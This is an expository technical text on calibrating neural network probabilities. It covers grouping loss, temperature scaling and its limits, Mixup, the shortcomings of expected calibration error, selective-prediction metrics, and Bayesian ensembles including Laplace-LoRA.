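Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true probability for a single photograph. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) found a way to estimate a lower bound on this loss. They put predictions with similar confidence into bins, as for the expected calibration error, and then split each bin into regions with a decision tree that uses the network's last hidden layer. They fit the tree on half of the data to find where the network tends to be right or wrong, and use the other half to measure the network's accuracy in each region.

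If accuracy differs between regions with the same confidence, there is grouping loss. The raw differences overstate it because small regions differ somewhat by chance and the predictions in a bin don't all have exactly the same confidence. The estimate corrects for both, but it is a lower bound because it misses variation inside a region.

The researchers tested 15 image models trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, most had substantial grouping loss, which isotonic regression didn't remove. After recalibration, a small ConvNeXt network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. After looking at the images, the researchers thought the regions differed in realism or type of rendition. A vision Transformer with slightly higher accuracy had less grouping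 loss than ConvNeXt, so grouping loss can't be judged from accuracy alone.

They found little or no grouping loss on ImageNet's ordinary held-out photographs. The result was similar for text. They trained BART, a Transformer language model, on five topics to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, and detected grouping loss on five new topics but not on the original five.

A lower bound near zero doesn't rule out grouping loss, since a better way of splitting the bins might reveal some. Still, these results suggest that recalibration can often fix most of the error in a network's confidence on in-distribution data. On shifted data, it can fix a smaller share. The tree used the network's last hidden layer, so on ImageNet-R the network had represented differences between images that its confidence didn't reflect.

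### What one temperature leaves fixed

Temperature scaling keeps each input's ranking of the classes. With two classes, it also keeps the ranking of inputs by confidence, because the confidence is $1/(1 + \exp(-g/T))$, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits, and this increases with $g$ at every temperature. A two-class system that answers only the half of its questions with the highest confidence would therefore answer the same questions before and after scaling.

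With three or more classes that ranking can flip, as the previous section showed, because confidence then depends on more than one gap. For three classes, with gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$ from the top logit to the others,

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-g_1/T) + \exp(-g_2/T)}$$

| Gaps from the top logit | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

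The input in the first row has one close competitor to the top class, and the input in the second row has two that are slightly further behind. At low temperatures the smallest gap matters most, so the second input gets the higher confidence. At high temperatures the sum of the gaps matters, so the first does. Fitting a temperature can therefore change which inputs a system abstains on. Berta and colleagues note that on data with three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change AUROC, a measure of how well a class's probability ranks the inputs that belong to the class above those that don't.

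This is consistent with the earlier claim that temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged. Refinement error depends on the whole output vector, and scaling loses no information because the original vector can be recovered from the scaled one and the temperature. A threshold on confidence uses only one number from that vector, and temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by that number.

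Histogram binning loses information because it merges different outputs. Suppose a calibrated two-class model predicts a probability of 0.6 for half of its inputs and 0.8 for the other half, and a bin replaces both with 0.7. The model is still calibrated, but its single-outcome Brier score rises by 0.01, and all of the increase is grouping loss.

### When one temperature is enough

Berta and colleagues describe a setting in which one temperature removes all of the calibration error. It extends the bell-curve example from the previous section to inputs with many features. The two classes are equally common, and their features follow normal distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The classifier is linear, with a logit of $w^\top x$ for input $x$. Two numbers then describe it:

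$$\text{confidence level} = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad \text{expertise level} = \frac{2\, w^\top \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

Doubling all the weights doubles the confidence level but does not change the expertise level, which depends only on the direction of $w$. The error rate and the refinement error depend only on the expertise level. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal, so the right temperature is the confidence level divided by the expertise level. The earlier example had logits with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 8. Its confidence level is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, and its expertise level is 4/2.83, or about 1.41, so $T = 2$, as before. The classifier gets 24% of inputs wrong at any temperature.

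With three or more classes, the same kind of analysis leads to matrix scaling, and Berta and colleagues use this reasoning to justify their penalised matrix method.

### Refine, then calibrate

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's confidence matches its accuracy. An image network often becomes overconfident while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart, so its calibration and refinement errors are lowest at different times. Engineers commonly save the network after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest log loss on held-out data. That version is a compromise between the two errors.

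Berta and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature after every training pass and keeping the version with the lowest log loss *after* scaling. In effect, this selects the network by its refinement error and leaves the calibration error for later. They trained two image networks ten times on each of three datasets. The table gives the average log loss on test images, with temperature scaling applied to the chosen version in both columns.

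| Network and dataset | Chosen by log loss before scaling | Chosen by log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvements are modest, but they add little overhead. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy didn't rise, and its Brier score fell only from 0.367 to 0.366. The gain in log loss probably comes mostly from images whose true class received a very low probability, since log loss penalises those far more than the Brier score does.

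The researchers also tested the method on 196 tabular datasets. Its advantage became clear at around 10,000 examples, while results on smaller datasets were noisy. Their theoretical analysis of logistic regression predicts that the order can reverse when only a few features are informative, so that refinement error reaches its minimum first. The predicted reduction in log loss ranges from almost nothing to 25%, depending on the setting.

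### When classes overlap

Using a single temperature can also fail badly. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies data with $k$ classes in which some inputs could equally well belong to either of two classes. For example, a photograph of a dog might be equally likely to show a husky or a malamute. The correct output for such a photograph is 0.5 for each breed and zero for every other class.

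Chidambaram and Ge assume that the network has fitted its training labels completely. On each training example, the logit of the given label exceeds every other logit by more than $\log k$, while the other logits differ from one another by at most a constant. They also assume that the logits change little between an example and its near neighbours. The large gap is realistic for networks trained to zero training error. In their CIFAR-10 network, the largest logit on training images averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4.

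An invented case with 100 classes shows how the proof works. A training photograph is labelled "husky" but could just as well show a malamute. The network gives "husky" a high logit and the other 99 classes equal, lower ones. Raising the temperature spreads probability from "husky" equally over the other classes, so "malamute" never gets more than 1/100. Half of the new photographs that look like this one are malamutes, and each incurs a log loss of at least $\log 100$, or 4.6. The best temperature gives "husky" 0.5 and "malamute" about 0.005, for an average log loss of 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities.

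By the general theorem, even with the best possible temperature, the error is at least proportional to $(1 - \alpha - 1/k)\log k$, where $1 - \alpha$ is the share of a class that overlaps with another. More calibration data wouldn't help, because this bound holds even when the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled model as asymptotically no better than random, which is true of how fast the error grows with the number of classes, since the error of random guessing also grows like $\log k$. The scaled model can still have a lower error. In the case above, its error is 2.99, while guessing evenly among the 100 classes would give 4.61.

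The theorem measures error as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities for each input. This distance includes grouping loss as well as calibration error, so a large error may be one that no recalibration can fix. In the husky case, however, recalibration could fix nearly all of the error. A function that replaced a confident "husky" with 0.5 for each of the two breeds would reach a log loss of 0.69. Matrix scaling can represent such a function, though it needs enough calibration data to learn which classes overlap. The theorem therefore shows the limits of a single temperature, which more flexible recalibration methods may not share.

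### Mixup and a test that went wrong

Chidambaram and Ge contrast temperature scaling with Mixup, which changes the training data. Mixup blends pairs of training examples and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If an image is 70% husky and 30% malamute, the network trains towards probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. An input in the region where two classes overlap lies between examples of both, so training pushes the network to divide the probability between them.

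Chidambaram and Ge prove that a version of Mixup keeps the error below a constant, no matter how many classes there are or how much they overlap. The proof needs stronger assumptions than the result on temperature scaling. For example, classes that don't overlap must lie far apart, and the blended examples must cover nearly all of the data. This version of Mixup blends $d + 1$ examples at a time for inputs with $d$ features, which is impractical for images. They conjecture that blending two is enough for real networks.

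The temperatures in their experiments were probably badly fitted, which casts doubt on the huge advantage Mixup appears to have. In the hardest test, two classes with 300 features were so close together that even an ideal classifier would be right only about 53% of the time. Ordinary training followed by temperature scaling gave a log loss of 4.30, compared with 0.82 for Mixup. As the temperature rises, every two-class probability approaches 0.5 and the log loss approaches $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the network has learned. A temperature of a million would therefore have beaten both results, as well as the best variant of Mixup in that test, which blended five examples at a time and scored 0.74.

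The paper's appendix supports this reading with log losses before and after scaling for three image datasets, each with three levels of deliberately wrong training labels. Scaling reduced the loss by about 9% in all nine cases, for example from 2.21 to 2.01 on clean CIFAR-10 and from 8.78 to 8.02 on the noisiest version of CIFAR-100. When confident mistakes dominate the loss, dividing the logits by $T$ divides the loss by roughly $T$, so the fitted temperature must have been close to 1.1 nearly every time. In six cases, the scaled loss was still higher than $\log k$, the loss a very high temperature would have given.

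Chidambaram and Ge write that a large temperature would not have been optimal for log loss, but this is inconsistent with their own results. They followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, so the convergence fault in the original code may be the cause. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes the best possible temperature, but we can't tell from the experiments how much better Mixup is than a properly fitted temperature.

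Other research suggests that Mixup's advantage may disappear in such a comparison. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, cite a finding by Wang and others that Mixup can make calibration worse once temperature scaling is applied. They attribute part of this problem to blends of very different examples, which may resemble a third class or nothing at all. They prove that the chance of a wrong label has a lower bound that rises with the distance between the two classes. In their experiments, blending only similar images gave better calibration than blending dissimilar ones. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem likewise concerns a version of Mixup that blends only examples within a fixed distance of each other.

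Mixup can also overcorrect. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that Mixup's blended labels push networks towards underconfidence. Averaging several such networks made the underconfidence worse with all three ensemble methods. The paper's remedy is to apply Mixup only to the classes on which the network tends to be overconfident. Adding temperature scaling to that remedy improved calibration further on in-distribution test data, but not on shifted data.

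## How should calibration methods be measured and compared?

A poorly chosen measure can make a comparison misleading, as badly fitted temperatures did in the Mixup experiments. Expected calibration error, the most common measure, is unsuitable for ranking calibration methods. Its value depends on the choice of bins and the size of the test set, and a model can lower it by discarding useful information.

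### Errors that cancel and errors that come from chance

Suppose 200 of a model's predictions have confidences between 0.8 and 0.9.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 100 | 89 | −0.08 |
| 0.89 | 100 | 81 | +0.08 |

If one bin covers the whole confidence range, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Splitting the range into two bins at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.08, although the model is the same. The model's more confident answers are less accurate than its less confident ones.

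Fewer errors cancel within narrower bins, but each bin also holds fewer predictions, so chance has a larger effect. If a perfectly calibrated model has 50 predictions in a bin, all at a confidence of 0.8, the share of correct answers will differ from 80% by about 4.5 percentage points on average. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences don't cancel across bins. If all the bins were like this one, the model's ECE would be about 0.045 even though its true calibration error is zero. With 5,000 predictions per bin, it would be about 0.0045.

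This bias varies between models. At a confidence of 0.99, a bin of 50 predictions has a chance error of only about 0.012. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) gives unequal bias as one reason not to compare models by ECE.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem that no estimator of squared calibration error is accurate for every data distribution, however large the sample. For example, suppose a two-class model's outputs all lie very close to 0.5 and never repeat. If every outcome is a fair coin flip, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. If each output value instead has a fixed outcome, yes or no, in no discernible pattern, the model is off by about 0.5 every time. A sample looks the same in both cases because no value occurs twice. The second case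 is contrived, and practical estimators rule it out by assuming that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

### Better estimates of the same error

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, which avoids nearly empty bins. Debiased estimators subtract the error that chance alone would produce. Smooth estimators have no bins and compare each confidence with a weighted average of outcomes at nearby confidences.

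Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, has no bins and no settings to choose. It sorts two-class predictions by their probability $p_i$ and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so their products do too. Where a model's probabilities are too high, both errors tend to be negative and the product tends to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and in Chatterjee and Barber's experiments, some of them on Amazon and Yelp reviews, it came closer to the true value than binning did.

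The disadvantage of rankECE is noise, because it pairs each prediction only with its two neighbours. With 10,000 predictions near 0.5, chance alone moves rankECE by about 0.0025, which is also its value for a model that is off by five percentage points everywhere ($0.05^2$). A single large bin would easily detect that model's miscalibration.

The estimator in *V-ECE* uses held-out data to avoid mistaking noise for miscalibration. It divides the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration on four and evaluates it on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. For two classes, the estimated error is

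$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(y_i - p_i),$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the recalibration raises $p_i$ and −1 if it lowers it. If the direction is always right, the average equals the true calibration error, apart from sampling noise. Wrong directions reduce it, so the estimate tends to be too low rather than too high.

To test this on models with a known calibration error, the researchers took real models' predictions on tabular data, fitted a separate model of how often each outcome followed each prediction, and drew new labels from it. The two-class models had a median calibration error of only 0.012. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. Even so, ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default held-out method on these two-class models. With three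 or more classes, the new method beat every alternative but typically recovered only about 72% of the absolute error.

### A trivial method that wins on ECE

A better estimate of calibration error still doesn't measure whether the probabilities are informative. The spam filter that always outputs 50% had an ECE of zero, and a highly accurate model can also have an ECE of zero if it gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

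Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrate this with a method they call mean replacement. It keeps a model's predicted classes but replaces every confidence with the model's accuracy on the calibration set, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. They tried it on a popular vision Transformer, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs for calibration and 40,000 for testing.

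| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the best ECE and loses no accuracy, although it reports the same 85% confidence however clear or unclear the image is. Its ECE was also 0.002 when measured with equal-mass bins or a smooth estimator. Log loss reveals the problem because, when the model is wrong, the true class gets a probability of about 0.15/999, and each such image adds 8.8 to the total. Chidambaram and Ge list influential papers on Mixup, ensembles and language models that reported only accuracy and ECE or close variants of it. They don't dispute those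 papers' findings, but accuracy and ECE alone could not have revealed the flaw in a method like mean replacement.

The proper score has to cover the whole output vector. Suppose a model with 100 classes is always wrong, with confidence just above 0.01. The squared error between its confidence and its correctness is about 0.0001, which looks excellent, but its Brier score over all classes is about 0.99.

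To compare recalibrations of one model, Berta and colleagues recommend post-hoc improvement, which is the loss before recalibration minus the loss after it. Recalibration can't reduce refinement error, so any improvement must come from lower calibration error, and any information the method destroys reduces the measured improvement. In the table, temperature scaling improves the Brier score by 0.008 and mean replacement worsens it by 0.048. Across the CalArena benchmark, binning methods ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to log loss because a single zero probability can make log loss infinite.

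Post-hoc improvement doesn't work for comparing different models, though. A badly calibrated model has more room to improve, so a large drop in loss may only mean that the model was badly calibrated to begin with. Different models should be compared by the loss that remains after recalibration.

### When reporting the truth costs points

A forecaster who reports every true probability can get a worse ECE than one who always reports the same number. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which people's true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Without bins, ECE compares each distinct forecast with the average outcome among the people who received it. The truthful forecaster gives everyone a different number, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. If a forecaster always reports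 0.5, ECE compares 0.5 with the average outcome for the whole group, and with 1,000 people the expected ECE is about 0.013.

Binning shrinks the truthful forecaster's disadvantage but doesn't reverse it. The absolute errors of separate bins can never add up to less than the absolute error of all the forecasts together, so replacing every forecast with their average never increases the ECE. Hartline and colleagues found the same flaw in every calibration measure known at the time and designed one without it, for events that either happen or don't. Their averaged two-bin error (ATB) cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point $q$ and squares the total error on each side:

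$$\text{ATB} = E_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,p_i<q}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,p_i\ge q}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

ATB always divides by $n^2$, whereas ordinary binned measures divide each bin's error by the size of the bin, which depends on the forecasts. Chance therefore adds the same expected amount to every forecaster's ATB score, $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the true probability for person $i$. The rest of the expected score can't be negative and is zero for a truthful forecaster, so no other forecasts have a lower expected score. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) applies the same requirement to forecasts made one after another, where each forecast can take earlier outcomes into account.

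ATB removes the incentive to misreport but barely rewards forecasters for knowing more. In the example with 1,000 people, the truthful forecaster has an expected score of 0.00024, and the one who always reports 0.5 has an expected score of 0.00025. Both are calibrated, so a measure of calibration can reasonably score them almost the same, but this means ATB can't replace a proper scoring rule.

### Answering only when confident

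If a system can abstain, it matters whether its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. ECE doesn't measure this. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi et al., 2025) points out that averaging within a bin can hide wrong answers that are as confident as the right ones around them.

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$. Two quantities describe the result:

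$$\text{coverage} = P(\hat{P} \ge \tau), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid \hat{P} \ge \tau).$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that other losses can replace the error rate, which helps when some classes are rare.

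Temperature scaling can change coverage at a fixed threshold without changing any predicted class. Here are five inputs to a two-class model, with the gap between the two logits for each.

| Logit gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at $T = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confidence at $T = 2$ | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the system answers three questions before temperature scaling and one afterwards. If the threshold is then lowered to 0.8, it answers the same three again. A graph of accuracy against the confidence threshold therefore reflects both the quality of the confidence ranking and the temperature. Ashukha and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of rejected inputs instead.

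*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, illustrates the difference. Scaling with a single temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the risk-coverage curve unchanged. With three or more classes, this scaling can change the ranking slightly, as the previous section explained. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the resulting gains as small and cites evidence that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently make the ranking worse.

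Someone with a fixed threshold still needs calibrated confidences. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers, and reported the loss from decisions as well as the ranking. They set the acceptance threshold and the loss for abstaining before looking at the test data, so neither could be adjusted to favour a method.

To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers often average selective risk over all levels of coverage. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Suppose a system gives five answers, two of them wrong, and ranks them from most to least confident. If the wrong answers come third and fifth, the AURC is about 0.20. If they come first and fifth, it is about 0.50.

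| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, errors third and fifth | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Selective risk, errors first and fifth | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Generalised risk, errors third and fifth | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Generalised risk, errors first and fifth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

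Moving one error up two places raises AURC from 0.20 to 0.50, because a single error is a large share of the few answers given at low coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as excessive. Their alternative, generalised risk, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including those the system declined to answer. Its average, AUGRC, rises only from 0.16 to 0.24 for the same change. In their comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

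### Detecting errors and unrelated inputs

AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Used this way, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing this AUROC between models, because each model makes different errors and so has a different detection task. Suppose model A answers 100 questions, getting 80 right at a confidence of 0.9, 10 wrong at 0.9 and 10 wrong at 0.6. Its AUROC is 0.75. Model B is the same except that it gets the last 10 right, also at 0.9. Model B is perfectly calibrated, and its selective risk is lower at every level of coverage (10%, compared with at least 11% for model A). Yet its AUROC is only 0.5, because it doesn't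 make the errors that were easy to detect. AURC and AUGRC avoid this problem because they depend on the number of errors as well as their ranking.

For unrelated inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, no class is correct, so calibration, log loss and the Brier score are all undefined. AUROC can still be computed, as the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random unrelated one. This version *is* comparable between models, as Ashukha and colleagues note, because every model separates the same two sets of inputs.

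A high AUROC here doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold will work. If every animal got a confidence of 0.97 and every house number 0.96, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.9 would accept every house number. The measure also penalises a model for giving low confidence to a blurry photo of a cat, since the photo counts as an input that should get high confidence.

### Fit a temperature for every method first

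An uncertainty-aware model may have a lower log loss than an ordinary one because it has learned something the other has not, or only because its logits are better scaled. Adjusting a single number, the temperature, could fix a difference in scale. To separate these explanations, Ashukha and colleagues compare log losses only after giving each method its own best temperature. They argue that comparisons without this step can produce an arbitrary ranking.

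The rule applies to ensembles too. An ensemble has no single set of logits, but one can divide the logarithms of its averaged probabilities by $T$. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 in a two-class problem, the average is 0.80, and a temperature of 0.8 raises it to 0.85. Berta and colleagues fitted every method in CalArena to probabilities in this way. On the image tasks, where they could check, this was never significantly worse than using the original logits.

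The clearest evidence for the rule comes from Ashukha and colleagues, who gave each member of an ImageNet ensemble a differently cropped and flipped version of the photograph. This raised the ensemble's accuracy but worsened its log loss, because the severe crops made a nearly correct temperature wrong. After temperature scaling, the ensemble had a better log loss with the cropping than without it. In the same study, several methods that represent uncertainty in the weights lost much of their apparent advantage over ordinary networks once every model had a fitted temperature.

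Those experiments used only convolutional networks, an older design than the Transformer. But in later comparisons of training losses by Wang and colleagues and by Horowitz and Gal, fitting a temperature also reversed or removed many of the differences in ECE.

A calibration method must be tested on different examples from those used to fit it. When there is no separate calibration set, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and measure the loss on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results.

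Comparing methods after temperature scaling has limits. A team with no labelled data to spare for recalibration will use the raw probabilities, so the raw comparison is the relevant one for them. A single temperature may also suit some methods better than others, in which case it is fairer to recalibrate them all with the same, more flexible method. The scaled log loss also follows accuracy closely (the correlation was above 0.95 in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments), so a method can score best just by getting more answers right. Reporting accuracy as well makes this visible. On shifted data, the comparison should normally keep the temperature fitted on in-distribution data, since fitting a new one would require labels that the model's users may not have.

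## What do several sets of weights add to a single probability?

A calibrated model can give a coin a 50% chance of heads for two different reasons. The coin may be fair, or it may come from a batch in which half the coins land heads 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the model can't tell which kind it is. In both cases heads come up half the time overall, so 50% is calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses coins like these to illustrate how far a calibrated model can be from the true probabilities. This error is the grouping loss described earlier.

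Recalibration can't distinguish the fair coin from the biased one, because the model outputs 0.5 for both. The distinction matters because studying the biased coin could raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 95%, while studying the fair coin wouldn't help. With several sets of weights, we can also measure how much their predictions differ, which might distinguish the two cases.

### Disagreement between plausible weights

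Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, though many others would usually fit the training data about as well. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior distribution over weights and updates it on the training data $D$. The result, the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. The prediction is an average over the posterior, which a program approximates by drawing $N$ sets of weights and averaging their probabilities:

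$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, w_n) \approx \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Call each set of weights a member. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the entropy $H$ in bits, with 1 bit for an even chance between two outcomes. The disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n).$$

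| Members' probability of heads | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half at 0.7, half at 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The averaged probability is the same in every row, and only the last column separates a coin that every member gives a 50% chance of heads from one on which their predictions differ. Researchers commonly interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is also the information one new label is expected to give about which member is right, so it is a natural score for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label next.

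*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar split using squares instead of logarithms. It measures uncertainty by $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which makes disagreement the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For the last row of the table, the total of 0.5 is 0.095 from the members' own uncertainty plus 0.405 from disagreement.

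Averaging improves the Brier score over a typical member's by exactly this variance. If the coin lands heads, the members at 0.95 score 0.005 and those at 0.05 score 1.805, for an average of 0.905. The averaged forecast scores 0.5, which is 0.405 lower. So disagreement between members can be useful even to someone who only looks at the averaged probability.

### Four ways to obtain the members

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size. The four common methods differ in how they approximate it.

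The members of a deep ensemble are copies of a model trained separately, each starting from different random weights and seeing the training examples in a different order, so they end at different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard because most methods that need less compute explore only the neighbourhood of one solution.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each input through the network several times. Each random pattern of zeros acts as a different member of an ensemble.

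The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and places a normal distribution around those values. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat:

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights, $F$ is an estimate of the loss's curvature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose a model has one weight, the logit for heads, and half of $n$ flips came up heads. The curvature is $n/4$, so without a prior the standard deviation of the logit is $2/\sqrt{n}$. After 10 flips this is 0.63, which corresponds to probabilities of heads between about 0.35 and 0.65. After 1,000 flips the range is 0.48 to 0.52. The model predicts 50% both times, but its plausible weights disagree far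 more after 10 flips.

Variational inference learns a distribution over the weights during training. Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. At every step the program draws $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and adjusts both numbers to reduce

$$-E_q[\log P(D \mid w)] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

The first term is the loss on the training data. The second is a distance between the learned distribution $q$ and the prior, and it keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero.

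| Method | Training | Making one prediction with ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | ten full runs | ten passes, with ten stored sets of weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one run | ten passes |
| Laplace approximation | one run, then a curvature estimate | one pass plus gradients, and much more memory |
| Variational inference | one run with about twice as many parameters | ten passes |

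The Laplace row describes the linearised version, which converts the uncertainty in the weights into a normal distribution over each input's logits and averages the softmax over that distribution. Two inputs can have the same logits but different amounts of uncertainty about them. In a two-class problem, for example, the ordinary network gives two inputs the same confidence of 0.98 if both have a gap of 4 between their logits. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first input and 3 for the second, averaging gives confidences of about 0.98 and 0.87. This has the same effect as a temperature close to 1 for the first input and about 2.1 for the second, which is how weight uncertainty could reduce refinement error.

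### Making it affordable with low-rank adapters

All this takes a lot of compute and memory for a large language model. With 7 billion weights, the curvature matrix would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. Most recent work therefore treats only a small set of added weights as uncertain.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by leaving each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adding the product of two thin matrices:

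$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way, training about 6 million weights.

Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these adapters and called the method Laplace-LoRA. Even 6 million weights are too many for a full curvature matrix, so they gave each layer its own block, approximated each block by a product of two smaller matrices, and compressed the larger of the two again. Laplace-LoRA took 1% to 5% more memory and up to 14% more time than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

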